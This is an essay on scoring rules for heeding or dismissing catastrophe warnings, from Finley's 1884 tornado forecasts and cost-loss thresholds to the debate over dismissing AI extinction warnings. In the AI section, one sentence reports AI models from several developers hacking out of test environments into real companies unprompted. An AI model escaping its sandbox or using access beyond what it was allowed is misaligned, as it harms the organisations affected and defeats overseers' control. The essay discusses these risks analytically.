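# Dismissing Catastrophe Warnings: Accuracy, Expected Loss and Irreversible Error

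## How a rule for dismissing warnings is scored

Blanket dismissal is the rule of treating every warning of catastrophe as false without examining it. A person who follows it carries on as before when told that a dam will burst, that the banks will fail or that the world will end. Where true warnings are rare, this person will nearly always be right but will miss the true one, and the loss from a single miss can exceed everything saved by a lifetime of ignoring false warnings.

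Whether a rule for dismissing warnings is sensible depends on how one scores it. One could count how often it gives the right answer, add up the losses it causes, with each error weighted by its size, or ask whether the people who follow it for a long time survive. The same rule can rank first by one standard and last by another, so two people may agree on every fact about past warnings and still disagree about the rule.

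Meteorologists ran into the problem in 1884, over tornadoes, with numbers small enough to check by hand.

### Four outcomes, and two things called the hit rate

A listener either heeds a warning or dismisses it. Heeding a warning means taking costly protective action because of it, which people can do even if they think the warning is probably false, just as they insure houses they don't expect to burn. There are four possible outcomes. Heeding a warning is a hit if the catastrophe comes and a false alarm if it doesn't. Dismissing a warning is a miss if the catastrophe comes and a correct rejection (weather forecasters say "correct negative") if it doesn't. Dismissing every warning therefore produces only misses and correct rejections.

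"Hit rate" is a poor name for a score here because it has two meanings. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, by the philosophers Ebert and Milne (2022), lists it among the common names for the share of all forecasts that prove correct, but later uses it for the share of actual events that were forecast. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives only the second meaning. For most forecasters the two figures differ somewhat. For a rule that dismisses every warning, the first is close to 100% and the second is exactly zero, so anyone who quotes the rule's "hit rate" can make it look excellent or useless without saying anything false.

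Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, and the detection rate is the share of real catastrophes whose warnings people heed.

Expected loss, unlike either of those terms, takes costs into account. It is the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. A one-in-fifty chance of losing $10,000 has an expected loss of $200. Paying $150 to remove that chance therefore lowers the expected loss to $150, even though forty-nine times in fifty the $10,000 would not have been lost anyway.

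### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experiment in forecasting tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he studied the surface weather maps and declared conditions in each district favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. A tornado forecast counted as correct only if a funnel cloud's path lay clearly inside the district during that period. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy 1996) pools the three months of results into one table.

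| | Tornado came | No tornado came | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Nearly all the percentages of correct forecasts that Finley published were above 95%. For the pooled table, the percentage is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%.

Two months later G. K. Gilbert of the US Geological Survey replied in the same journal that the method contained a "serious fallacy". The method treated forecasts of tornadoes and forecasts of no tornadoes as equally difficult, even though tornadoes were very rare. Somebody who said "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. A letter in *Science*, signed only "G.", had already pointed out that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could predict no tornadoes all season and score about as well as Finley.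 Ebert and Milne note that this observation is now called the accuracy paradox and that people still overlook it.

By issuing warnings, Finley turned 28 misses into hits and 72 correct negatives into false alarms. Accuracy weights every error equally, so by that measure the warnings produced a net loss of 44 correct answers.

Most of the 98.2% score comes from occasions when there was no warning to dismiss. Finley forecast "no tornado" 2,703 times, and on those occasions a person who followed his forecasts would have behaved the same way as one who dismissed every tornado warning. They would have behaved differently only on the 100 occasions when Finley forecast a tornado. Dismissing those warnings would have been right 72 times and wrong 28 times, an accuracy of 72%.

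The base rate, which is how often warnings of a given class turn out true, moves with the class in the same way. For Finley's warnings it was 28%. Had somebody issued a warning for every district in every period, it would have been 1.8%, the share of all occasions on which a tornado came. (Even these figures are a little soft. Finley conceded that the reports, from over 800 stations, were incomplete, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody saw.)

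### Gilbert's and Peirce's measures

Gilbert offered two replacements for accuracy. The "ratio of verification" leaves out the correct negatives and divides the hits by the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast or occurred, which gives 28 / (28 + 72 + 23), or 0.228. The "ratio of success" also corrects for hits expected by chance. A person who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions could expect 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8, of them to come true. Gilbert subtracted this from both the top and the bottom of the fraction and got 0.216.

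The logician and philosopher C. S. Peirce scored Finley's table differently in *Science* that November. He asked what fraction of the predictions an infallible forecaster would have to make, with a random guesser making the rest, to reproduce the table. That fraction is the detection rate minus the share of quiet occasions on which Finley raised a false alarm, or 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523.

| Score | Finley | Always "no tornado" | Always "tornado" |
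|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Detection rate | 54.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Gilbert's ratio of verification | 0.228 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Gilbert's ratio of success | 0.216 | 0 | 0 |
| Peirce's measure | 0.523 | 0 | 0 |

Peirce's measure gives a score of zero both to someone who never expects a tornado and to someone who always does. That seems right as a measure of skill, since neither uses any information about the weather. But skill isn't obviously what we want from a rule about catastrophe, because someone who lives permanently in a storm cellar shows no skill at predicting tornadoes but will not die in one.

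Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's score is the only one in the forecasting literature fit for rare and severe events, partly because a miss lowers it more than a false alarm does. On Finley's table, each miss lowers the score by 1/51 and each false alarm by 1/2,752, so one miss counts about as much as 54 false alarms. To illustrate, they compare two imaginary forecasters who are each right 505 times out of 511. The one with five false alarms and one miss scores 0.823, and the one with one false alarm and five misses scores 0.498.

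This is an improvement on accuracy, but the weights depend on how rare the event is when they should depend on how much harm it does. The 54 reflects how rare tornadoes were in the spring of 1884, and it would be the same if tornadoes did little damage. Ebert and Milne concede that the weighting would be a liability for severe events that are common.

Some participants in the argument doubted that any single number would do. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle, who had proposed two further measures, decided that correcting a mixed percentage for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". W. Köppen, writing in Germany, preferred to set out what followed each kind of forecast. A tornado came 28% of the time after Finley forecast one and 0.9% of the time after he forecast none. A person deciding whether to listen to Finley needs to know these two percentages and what is at stake.

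### Putting costs on the same table

Peirce's note contained a second formula, for the average profit per prediction. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast irradiation, writes it out in full:

(p × hits − l × false alarms) / N

Here p is the profit from a hit, l is the loss from a false alarm and N is the number of predictions. Murphy thinks this formula was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of the value of weather forecasts. For Finley's forecasts it gives (28p − 72l) / 2,803, which is positive when p is more than about 2.6 times l. Blanket dismissal earns zero whatever the values of p and l.

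Misses do not appear in Peirce's formula because it measures everything against doing nothing, and a person who does nothing suffers every miss anyway. The losses are easier to see with the misses put back. Let C be the cost of protecting one district for one period, and L the loss if a tornado strikes a district that has not protected itself. Suppose, to keep things simple, that protection prevents the whole loss. Then over the three months:

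- a district that never protects itself, taken together with the other 17, loses 51L;
- districts that follow Finley pay 100C for the warnings and lose 23L to the tornadoes that Finley missed;
- districts that always protect themselves pay 2,803C.

The cheapest policy depends on the loss ratio, L/C, the loss from one miss divided by the cost of heeding one warning. "Never" and Finley cost the same when 51L = 100C + 23L. That gives 28L = 100C, or a loss ratio of about 3.6. Finley and "always" cost the same when 100C + 23L = 2,803C, which gives a loss ratio of about 118. The cheapest policy is to ignore Finley below 3.6, follow Finley between 3.6 and 118, and stay protected all the time above 118.

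| Loss ratio (L/C) | Never protect | Follow Finley | Always protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **102** | 146 | 2,803 |
| 10 | 510 | **330** | 2,803 |
| 50 | 2,550 | **1,250** | 2,803 |
| 200 | 10,200 | 4,700 | **2,803** |

*Total cost over the 2,803 occasions, in multiples of C, with the cheapest policy in bold.*

The "never" policy is more accurate in every row. At a loss ratio of 10, its losses are about 50% higher than those from following Finley, and at 200 they are more than three times those from permanent protection.

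Peirce's break-even point of 2.6 and the 3.6 found here are the same result. A hit saves L but still costs C, so its profit is L − C. When L is 3.6 times C, that profit is 2.6 times C.

Compared with perfect foresight, a false alarm wastes C and a miss wastes L − C. Accuracy counts the two errors equally, but they are equal only when L is twice C, so ranking policies by accuracy amounts to ranking them by expected loss for somebody whose loss ratio is 2. Peirce's skill measure, where one miss counts as much as 54 false alarms, suits somebody whose loss ratio is 55. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) reports a general form of this result for medical tests, in which the cutoff that maximizes Peirce's measure is also the best one for a doctor whose threshold for treating equals the prevalence of the disease. Choosing either score therefore assumes a particular loss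 ratio, even when people choose it to avoid putting a value on a catastrophe.

Nobody worked out what the loss ratio for a tornado would have been in 1884. C is the harder of its two terms to estimate, because it includes the hours of work lost across a whole district and the fright a warning causes. That fright worried US weather officials enough that they later banned the word "tornado" from forecasts.

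*Assessing the skill of yes/no predictions* defines a prediction as skilful only if, given the user's own losses, it is worth more than the user's best guess without it. Without Finley's forecasts, the best guess was "never" for anyone with a loss ratio under 55 and "always" for anyone above it. His forecasts do better than both policies for every loss ratio from 3.6 to 118, even though his false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were wrong, was 72%.

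### The probability at which a warning is worth heeding

The comparison of whole seasons can be shrunk to a single decision. A person hears a warning and thinks it has probability p of being true. Heeding it costs C for certain. Dismissing it costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, an expected loss of pL. Heeding is cheaper when C is less than pL, that is, when

p > C/L

C/L is the action threshold, the probability above which heeding a warning has the lower expected loss. It is 10% with a loss ratio of 10, and 0.5% with a loss ratio of 200. The break-even points follow from Köppen's two percentages. A warning from Finley meant a 28% chance of a tornado, which exceeds C/L when the loss ratio is above 1/0.28, or 3.6. An all-clear from Finley still left a 0.85% chance, which exceeds C/L when the loss ratio is above 118.

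The derivation doesn't require the person to believe the warning. At a loss ratio of 10, someone who is 85% sure that a warning is false should still act on it. Most everyday arguments about warnings probably go wrong because "it's very unlikely" sounds like a reason to do nothing, but whether it is one also depends on the loss ratio, which the speaker hasn't mentioned.

The idea is old. In 1890 a writer named Nichols, whom Murphy quotes at length, remarked that a probability high enough to justify a warning of tornadoes might not justify an ordinary forecast of rain: "the greater the importance the smaller need be the probability involved". Medicine arrived at the same rule. Rousson and Zumbrunn derive it by weighing the profit from treating a sick patient against the loss from treating a healthy one. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives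 a worked case: if missing a cancer does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure, then a patient should undergo the procedure only when the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. (The 4 in this example corresponds to a loss ratio of 5, since a patient with cancer has to go through the procedure as well.)

The threshold C/L depends heavily on three assumptions. The first is that protection prevents the whole loss, which it seldom does. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles to 2C/L, and if it prevents nothing, no probability is high enough. The other two are that consequences can be expressed as numbers and that the user is risk-neutral, caring only about the average expense over the long term. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists both as apparent deficiencies of the cost-loss model. These assumptions fit frost on an orchard fairly well,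 but they fit less well when the loss would end the user's chance of having a long term. If L has no upper limit, the threshold falls to zero and every warning becomes worth heeding, which many people regard as a reason to distrust the formula.

The loss ratio is often unknown, so the usual approach is to work through a range of ratios. *Decision curve analysis* describes a method, used in medicine since 2006, that plots the benefit of a test against intervening on every patient and intervening on none, across all the thresholds a reasonable doctor might hold. This is the same comparison as that of Finley with "always" and "never". *Community Odour Reports as a Forecastable Sensor of Fugitive Emissions* (2026) does something similar for yes/no alerts, then averages their economic value over a grid of cost-loss ratios. The average is a convenient single number, but it hides that different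 people should treat the same alert differently, which the range was meant to show.

### How much evidence to demand

A probability threshold is of little use to someone who has evidence but no probability estimate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from statistics in the 1950s to study perception, covers this case. It assumes that one can place the evidence for each warning on a single scale. Real catastrophes (the "signal") tend to produce stronger evidence than empty warnings (the "noise"), but the two ranges overlap, so no cutoff separates them cleanly.

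Performance then depends on sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity is how well the evidence distinguishes signal from noise. Psychologists measure it as d′, the distance between the signal and noise averages in units of their spread. (Doctors use "sensitivity" to mean the detection rate.) The criterion is how much evidence the person requires before raising the alarm. Moving it trades misses against false alarms but doesn't change d′. On the textbook assumption that signal and noise follow bell curves of equal width, Finley's table gives a respectable d′ of about 2.1.

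In these terms, blanket dismissal sets the criterion so high that no evidence can meet it. Sensitivity then makes no difference, so a skilled meteorologist and G.'s ignoramus get the same results if both dismiss every warning.

Where should the criterion go? Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, give the standard formula for the setting that maximizes expected value:

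β = [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)] × P(noise) / P(signal)

β is a likelihood ratio. It states how many times more probable the evidence must be if the catastrophe is real than if it is not, before one should act. V stands for the value of each outcome and P for a probability before any evidence has come in.

The numerator of the first fraction, V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm), is how much better off a person is staying put than taking protection when no disaster is coming. In the tornado case, this is C, the cost of protection. The larger this difference is, the stronger the evidence must be to justify acting.

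The denominator, V(hit) − V(miss), is what a person gains by acting when the catastrophe is real. For tornadoes, it is L − C. A larger gain lowers the threshold for acting.

P(noise) / P(signal) is the initial odds against a catastrophe. The rarer the event, the higher these odds and the stronger the evidence needed to heed a warning. On Finley's occasions, the odds were 2,752 to 51, or about 54 to 1.

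For tornadoes the formula reduces to β = 54 × C / (L − C). With a loss ratio of 2, the evidence has to be 54 times as probable under a tornado as under calm. With a loss ratio of 10, it has to be 6 times as probable. At 55, β is 1, so any evidence that favors a tornado is enough. At 200, β is 0.27, and people should take shelter even when the evidence mildly favors calm. Making the event ten times rarer raises the threshold about tenfold, and making the loss ten times larger lowers it by about as much. Catastrophes are typically both rarer and worse than ordinary misfortunes, so neither their rarity nor their size alone settles whether to demand more evidence for them or less.

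Finley was about 21 times as likely to warn on a tornado occasion as on a quiet one. That is above the threshold of 6 and well below the threshold of 54, which agrees with the cost table. The calculation can also be run backward to find the loss ratio that would justify his warnings. On the same bell-curve assumption, the weakest weather map on which Finley would have warned was about 6.5 times as probable before a tornado as before calm weather. That threshold is best for someone with a loss ratio of about 9. There is no sign that Finley thought about it this way.

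The formula is equivalent to the action threshold. Multiplying the initial odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the evidence, which exceed C/(L − C) exactly when p exceeds C/L. Rousson and Zumbrunn, working on medical tests, reach the same expression as the slope of the ROC curve at its best operating point. A ROC curve plots a test's detection rate against its false-alarm rate as the cutoff changes. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) traces the curve's use from the psychology of perception to radiology and then to machine learning.

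To defend blanket dismissal on grounds of expected loss, someone has to argue one of three things. The first two are that catastrophes of the kind in question never happen, or that acting on a true warning gains nothing. Either would make an infinitely high criterion optimal. If neither is true, the optimal criterion is finite, but dismissing every warning still does no harm as long as no warning ever comes with strong enough evidence to meet it. This third argument accepts that catastrophes are real and preventable, and claims only that the evidence behind warnings is always too weak to act on.

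### What it could mean for the rule to fit

All of this assumes that someone can fill in the formula. Luan and colleagues borrow a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage between small worlds, such as lotteries, where a person knows every possible outcome and its probability, and large worlds, where probabilities shift, surprises happen and there may be no single standard for judging a decision. Savage doubted that optimization methods built for small worlds describe how anyone could decide in large ones. Catastrophe warnings belong to large worlds almost by definition, because the probability is disputed, the loss is hard to estimate, and comparable cases may be centuries old or may not exist.

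A crude rule can be reasonable in such a world. Ecological rationality is the view that a simple rule is rational when it fits the environment in which it is used. On this view, blanket dismissal is judged by how it does among the warnings its followers actually meet, not by whether it follows from the axioms of probability or whether a cleverer rule is imaginable. Simple rules get some support from Luan and colleagues, who found that fast-and-frugal trees, which check a few cues in order and stop at the first decisive one, adapt well to the payoffs of a task. Blanket dismissal is even simpler than these trees because it checks no cues.

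The view, however, leaves room for several interpretations of "fits". The rule might fit because it is usually right, and by that standard it suited the American Midwest in 1884 better than Finley's forecasts did. It might fit because it leads to a lower average loss than the alternatives. The stakes are then part of the environment, so two farmers in the same district, with the same weather and forecasts, would need different rules if one had a loss ratio of 2 and the other of 10. Or it might fit in the biological sense, because those who follow it survive. A rule can have a low average loss and still fail by this last standard, because an average over 2,803 occasions assumes someone who lives through all of them, and a farmer killed by the first missed tornado does not benefit from the quiet days that follow.

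## The case for dismissing doom claims as a class

People who defend blanket dismissal of catastrophe warnings rarely call it that. They usually argue that, as a class, predictions that civilization is about to end have failed for a century, so a new one deserves little attention. The political scientist John Mueller has argued this way about war and terrorism and, since September 2026, about AI.

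### Mueller's argument and the warnings it answers

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon said both companies were racing to build AI that could improve itself and neither was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act in accordance with human goals, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system. He was talking about future systems, and considers the risk from existing models low, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

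Mueller (2026) replied on September 18 in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. He names neither man, but he answers a claim that matches Hubinger's, that there is a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade.

The reply is mostly a list of past warnings. After the First World War, in which armies used poison gas, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Armies hardly used gas in the next war. Soon after that war, H. G. Wells wrote that "the end of everything we call life" was close and unavoidable, while the historian Arnold Toynbee thought that wars were growing steadily more intense and had not yet reached their climax. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a prominent scholar of international relations, said that the world was heading for a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could prevent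 it, but no such war occurred. People then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and are now alarmed about AI.

Mueller is not alone in grouping these cases, whether or not they are a fair sample of past warnings. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. It cites a magazine that announced an age of famine in 1964, when the problem that followed was obesity. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts warnings about nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and AI in one series of predictions that industrial technology is about to destroy civilization.

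El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes a Bayesian argument from the record. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could redesign itself in a runaway process. Sixty years later nobody had seen this happen, so El Louadi thinks we should become more skeptical of near-term catastrophe. But for most of those sixty years no machine was remotely capable of trying, so the absence of a runaway process in that period is very weak evidence. El Louadi also found no autonomous agency in the record up to November 2025. By September 2026, Nolan reports, models from several developers had hacked out of test environments and into real companies without being asked to.

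Mueller also argues, quoting a *New York Times* editorial, that the forecasts fail because "human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". His example is the Cold War, in which the two sides deployed thousands of nuclear weapons and then gave up the contest with scarcely a shot fired. If he is right, the reason catastrophes are rare should apply to AI as well. But a society generally decides to restrain something because some of its members took a warning seriously. Dismissing every warning may therefore be a good bet for one person, who can rely on others to take warnings seriously, but it can't be advice for everybody.

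Mueller's last complaint is that forecasts given as probabilities are hard to discredit. Morgenthau predicted war with certainty, so he lost credibility as the peaceful years went by. But if we are all still here in a decade, Mueller writes, those who said 10% will be free to claim that they were 90 percent right.

He is correct that one outcome can hardly refute such a forecast. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at zero. They give survival probabilities of 90% and 100%, so surviving the decade favors the skeptic by a factor of 1/0.9, or 1.11. It would take 22 independent forecasts like this, with no extinction following any of them, to favor the skeptic by ten to one. A single forecast of a 10% chance of frost is just as hard to refute, though nobody calls it empty. Unlike frost forecasters, a forecaster of human extinction can't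 earn trust over thousands of nights.

So no track record obliges us to accept Hubinger's figure, but this doesn't show that the figure is too high. Mueller also can't dismiss it as small, because 10%, taken at face value, exceeds the action threshold of anyone with a loss ratio above 10. For his argument to work, the true probability must be far lower.

### How much lower it has to be

Mueller's earlier work on terrorism gives a way to find out. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, judge a security measure by four quantities: the loss from a successful attack (L), its probability (p), the share of the risk that the measure removes (R) and the cost of the measure (C). The measure pays for itself when

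p × L × R > C

This is the expected-loss rule from the tornado example, with an allowance for imperfect protection. They estimated that the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than before the September 11, 2001 attacks. They asked how many attacks a year there would have to be, without any protection, for the extra spending to break even. The table gives their answers, assuming the extra spending halves the risk.

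| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks per year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing (2013) | $500 million | 300 |
| London bombings (2005) | $5 billion | 30 |
| September 11 attacks | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 0.15 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

In the twelve years after 2001, there were 54 known cases of Islamist terrorists plotting or committing violence in the United States, and these led to 19 deaths. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase in homeland security spending was not justified.

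That conclusion is convincing for the smaller attacks but less so for the one in the last row. A 3% yearly chance of a nuclear explosion in Manhattan would have justified the entire sum, so the conclusion depends on their judgment that such an attack is very unlikely. Hardened cockpit doors and a program that lets pilots carry guns both pass their test, but somebody who dismissed all warnings of terrorism would have left the old doors in place.

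The formula can also be applied to Hubinger's warning. Mueller and Stewart value a life at the common figure of $6 million to $7 million. At $6.5 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $2.2 quadrillion. A program that cost $75 billion a year and halved the risk would break even if the yearly probability of catastrophe were about 1 in 15,000, or 0.07% per decade. Mueller could dismiss the warning on these terms only if Hubinger's 10% were about 150 times too high.

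It might be. Halving the risk is also a generous assumption when the company has no plan for removing it. But a factor of 150 needs an argument, and a list of failed prophecies is only part of one. The rest must be reasons to think that alarming numbers and the arguments behind them carry very little information.

### Why warnings are plentiful

One such reason is that people believe bad news easily. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* (2014), Daniel Fessler, Anne Pisor and Carlos Navarrete argued that natural selection has made us readier to believe claims about hazards than claims about benefits. A person who wrongly doubts that a berry is poisonous may die, while one who wrongly believes it only misses some food. In two American studies they found the predicted bias, most strongly among participants who saw the world as dangerous. They also found that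 hazards were more common than benefits in collections of urban legends from the internet and supernatural beliefs from cultures around the world.

This credulity was presumably a good policy when warnings came from neighbors who faced the same dangers, but it works less well when the person giving the warning gains from being heard. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 possible dangers is real and that people raise the alarm over 90% of the real ones. If they also raise it over 5% of the rest, about 1.8% of warnings are true. If the rewards of attention tempt them to raise it over half of the rest, only 0.18% are true, and heeding an average warning is worthwhile only at a loss ratio above about 556, up from about 57.

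Critics of the AI industry think something like this has happened. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, accuces Coxon and Hubinger of "criti-hype", which he defines as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, says that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry claims it will kill us all, and he links this to investment. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else.

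Both companies had a financial motive when Coxon resigned, because they were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. But that motive is a weak explanation for these particular warnings. Coxon gave up his job, denied that this was "a marketing stunt" and said that executives tone down their fears for the press. Researchers were also giving similar numbers before the share offerings. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

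Even where the charge is fair, a motive to exaggerate doesn't make the danger less likely. If people would issue a warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning isn't evidence either way, and listeners should keep the probability they assigned before hearing it. Jones himself thinks that AI systems building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure are serious risks, and worries that hype will make people stop believing in them.

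### Arguments that a listener cannot judge

Warnings can be checked individually instead of dismissed as a class. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030, but he finds some of Coxon's claims true, some speculative and some outside Coxon's expertise. His skeptical verdict applies to one warning, and reaching it took knowledge that most of us don't have.

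The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends people who dismiss arguments they lack the expertise to judge. In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around near-collisions between planets. Velikovsky's case seemed convincing, but so did the rebuttal, and then the reply to the rebuttal. Alexander concluded that in a field he knew little about, bad arguments could convince him as easily as good ones, so being convinced was no evidence that an argument was right, and the sensible response was to keep his previous opinion.

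In signal detection terms, Alexander had zero sensitivity when judging Velikovsky-style arguments. He was as likely to find a crank's argument persuasive as a scholar's, so the likelihood ratio was 1. A person in this position can reasonably be unmoved by a brilliant case for impending doom.

This is, I think it fair to say of few defenses of the rule, an argument that gets better as the warnings get cleverer.

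It still leaves the listener with the base rate, though, which has to be compared with C/L. If L is large enough relative to C, someone who can't tell good warnings from bad should heed all of them. Alexander also applied the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he didn't know, and kept trusting his own reasoning elsewhere.

Defenders can also cite research on simple rules. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, describe a method for deciding which heart attack patients are at high risk. If a patient's systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91, the risk is high. If it hasn't and the patient is under 62.5 years old, the risk is low. For older patients, the doctor checks for an abnormally fast heartbeat and classifies those who have one as high risk. These three questions sorted patients more accurately than some complex statistical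 methods. Simple rules often work well on new cases because they are less likely than elaborate formulas to fit chance patterns in the old ones.

Estimates of the chance of human extinction can draw on almost no past cases, so they may be mostly error. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 0.01%, and a person whose estimates vary widely around that figure acts only when an estimate reaches 1%. This person will act only when an estimate is at least 100 times too high, so every action will be a mistake that refusing to estimate would have prevented.

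The example works only if the true chance is below the threshold. If it were 5%, refusing to estimate would lead to the larger expected loss. The hospital rule also uses questions to sort patients. Blanket dismissal would be like sending every heart attack patient to the low-risk ward. That would be even quicker, and usually right if most of them survived, but it would put the high-risk patients there too.

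### Giraffes and false alarms

Animals face a version of this problem daily, since a giraffe that looks up at every noise eats less. Baotic and Szipl (2025), in *Predator experience enhances giraffe vigilance to oxpecker alarm calls*, tested 53 wild giraffes on seven private reserves in South Africa. Forty-six lived in areas without lions, and the other seven lived on a reserve where lions introduced in 2019 and 2020 had killed giraffes.

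The researchers played the harsh alarm call of the red-billed oxpecker from a hidden loudspeaker. This bird picks ticks off large mammals and calls when disturbed. For comparison they played the ordinary calls of a dove and an oriole. They recorded how quickly each giraffe stopped feeding and turned toward the sound, and how long it stayed alert.

The giraffes reacted faster to the alarm than to the other calls, and equally fast with or without lions nearby. But giraffes in the lion-free areas soon went back to feeding, while those living with lions kept watching. The giraffes living with lions scored about 1.5 and 1.7 points higher on a combined measure of vigilance than those in the two lion-free areas. For comparison, the average gap between responses to an alarm call and to a dove's coo was about 1.0. Responses to the dove and the oriole were the same everywhere.

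The sample included only seven animals from one lion reserve, so the result is suggestive at best. Baotic and Szipl acknowledge that other differences between the sites could have contributed, and the observer stayed in a vehicle where there were lions.

Still, the finding fits the idea that a sensible listener discounts alarms where danger is absent, though it fits blanket dismissal less well. The giraffes without lions looked up at every alarm, which took only a few seconds, and skipped only the longer watch, whereas a giraffe that dismissed all alarms would have kept eating. If the giraffes on the lion reserve had once been equally relaxed, they became more watchful within about four years of the lions' arrival.

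### When dismissing everything is cheapest

These arguments can be combined into one condition. Let b be the base rate for a class of warnings. Let λ be the likelihood ratio of the best evidence that any warning in the class offers. Dismissing the whole class has the lowest expected loss when even its best warning falls short of the threshold:

λ × b / (1 − b) < C / (RL − C)

If RL is less than C, the precaution costs more than it could save, and dismissal is the better choice at any probability. The table starts from a case that favors dismissal and then changes the assumptions.

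| Base rate | Best evidence (λ) | Loss ratio (L/C) | Share of loss prevented (R) | Probability after best warning | Action threshold | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 50 | 100% | 1.0% | 2% | Dismiss all |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 100% | 9.2% | 2% | Heed the best |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50 | 100% | 9.1% | 2% | Heed the best |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 100% | 1.0% | 0.2% | Heed the best |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 10% | 1.0% | 2% | Dismiss all |

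Dismissal is therefore best when true warnings are rare, the loss is modest compared with the cost of precautions, and listeners can't tell true warnings from false ones. The case for dismissal is also stronger when precautions barely work.

Costly precautions lower the loss ratio. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) estimate that the increase in American spending and other costs exceeded $1 trillion over the decade after September 11. The alarm behind it included an intelligence estimate of up to 5,000 al Qaeda operatives in the country, which proved far too high. Mueller and Stewart also cite 2,300 extra road deaths by the end of 2003, because people drove to avoid flying and airport screening.

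Doom claims meet some of these conditions better than others. Their base rate is low and their evidence is hard for outsiders to judge, but the loss ratio is far from modest. A person following the rule also cannot notice when a condition stops holding, because that would require examining a warning.

### Private people, experts and governments

After 2001, people often asked Gregory Treverton, a risk analyst at the RAND research institute, how to protect their families from terrorists. He told them that their chance of dying in an attack was essentially zero, so they should do nothing. He found this answer unsatisfying, but Mueller and Stewart think it was what people needed to hear. Later figures support them. Terrorists killed 19 people in twelve years in a country of some 310 million, which is a yearly risk of about 1 in 200 million.

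A private person can defend ignoring threats to the whole world more easily than ignoring a tornado. A farmer can climb into a storm cellar, but one household can do very little about a nuclear war or a superintelligent machine. R is then close to zero, and no probability is high enough to make the precaution worthwhile.

Unlike an individual citizen, a government can restrict a technology or strengthen cockpit doors. It is also responsible for everyone's combined losses, so a risk that is negligible to each citizen may be large to the state, and it can pay people to examine the evidence. Mueller and Stewart therefore hold officials to a stricter standard than the public. They criticize the Department of Homeland Security for scoring targets with a sum, in which the likelihood of an attack counts for up to 20 points and vulnerability and consequences for up to 80. Under this system, a target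 that nobody would ever attack could still qualify for protection. They propose multiplying probability by loss instead, which an official who dismissed every warning would also fail to do.

Experts have even less excuse for dismissing all doom claims, because doing so wastes their ability to tell good arguments from bad, which Alexander lacked when he read Velikovsky. Private citizens also vote, and a government is unlikely to restrain anything if its voters dismiss every warning.

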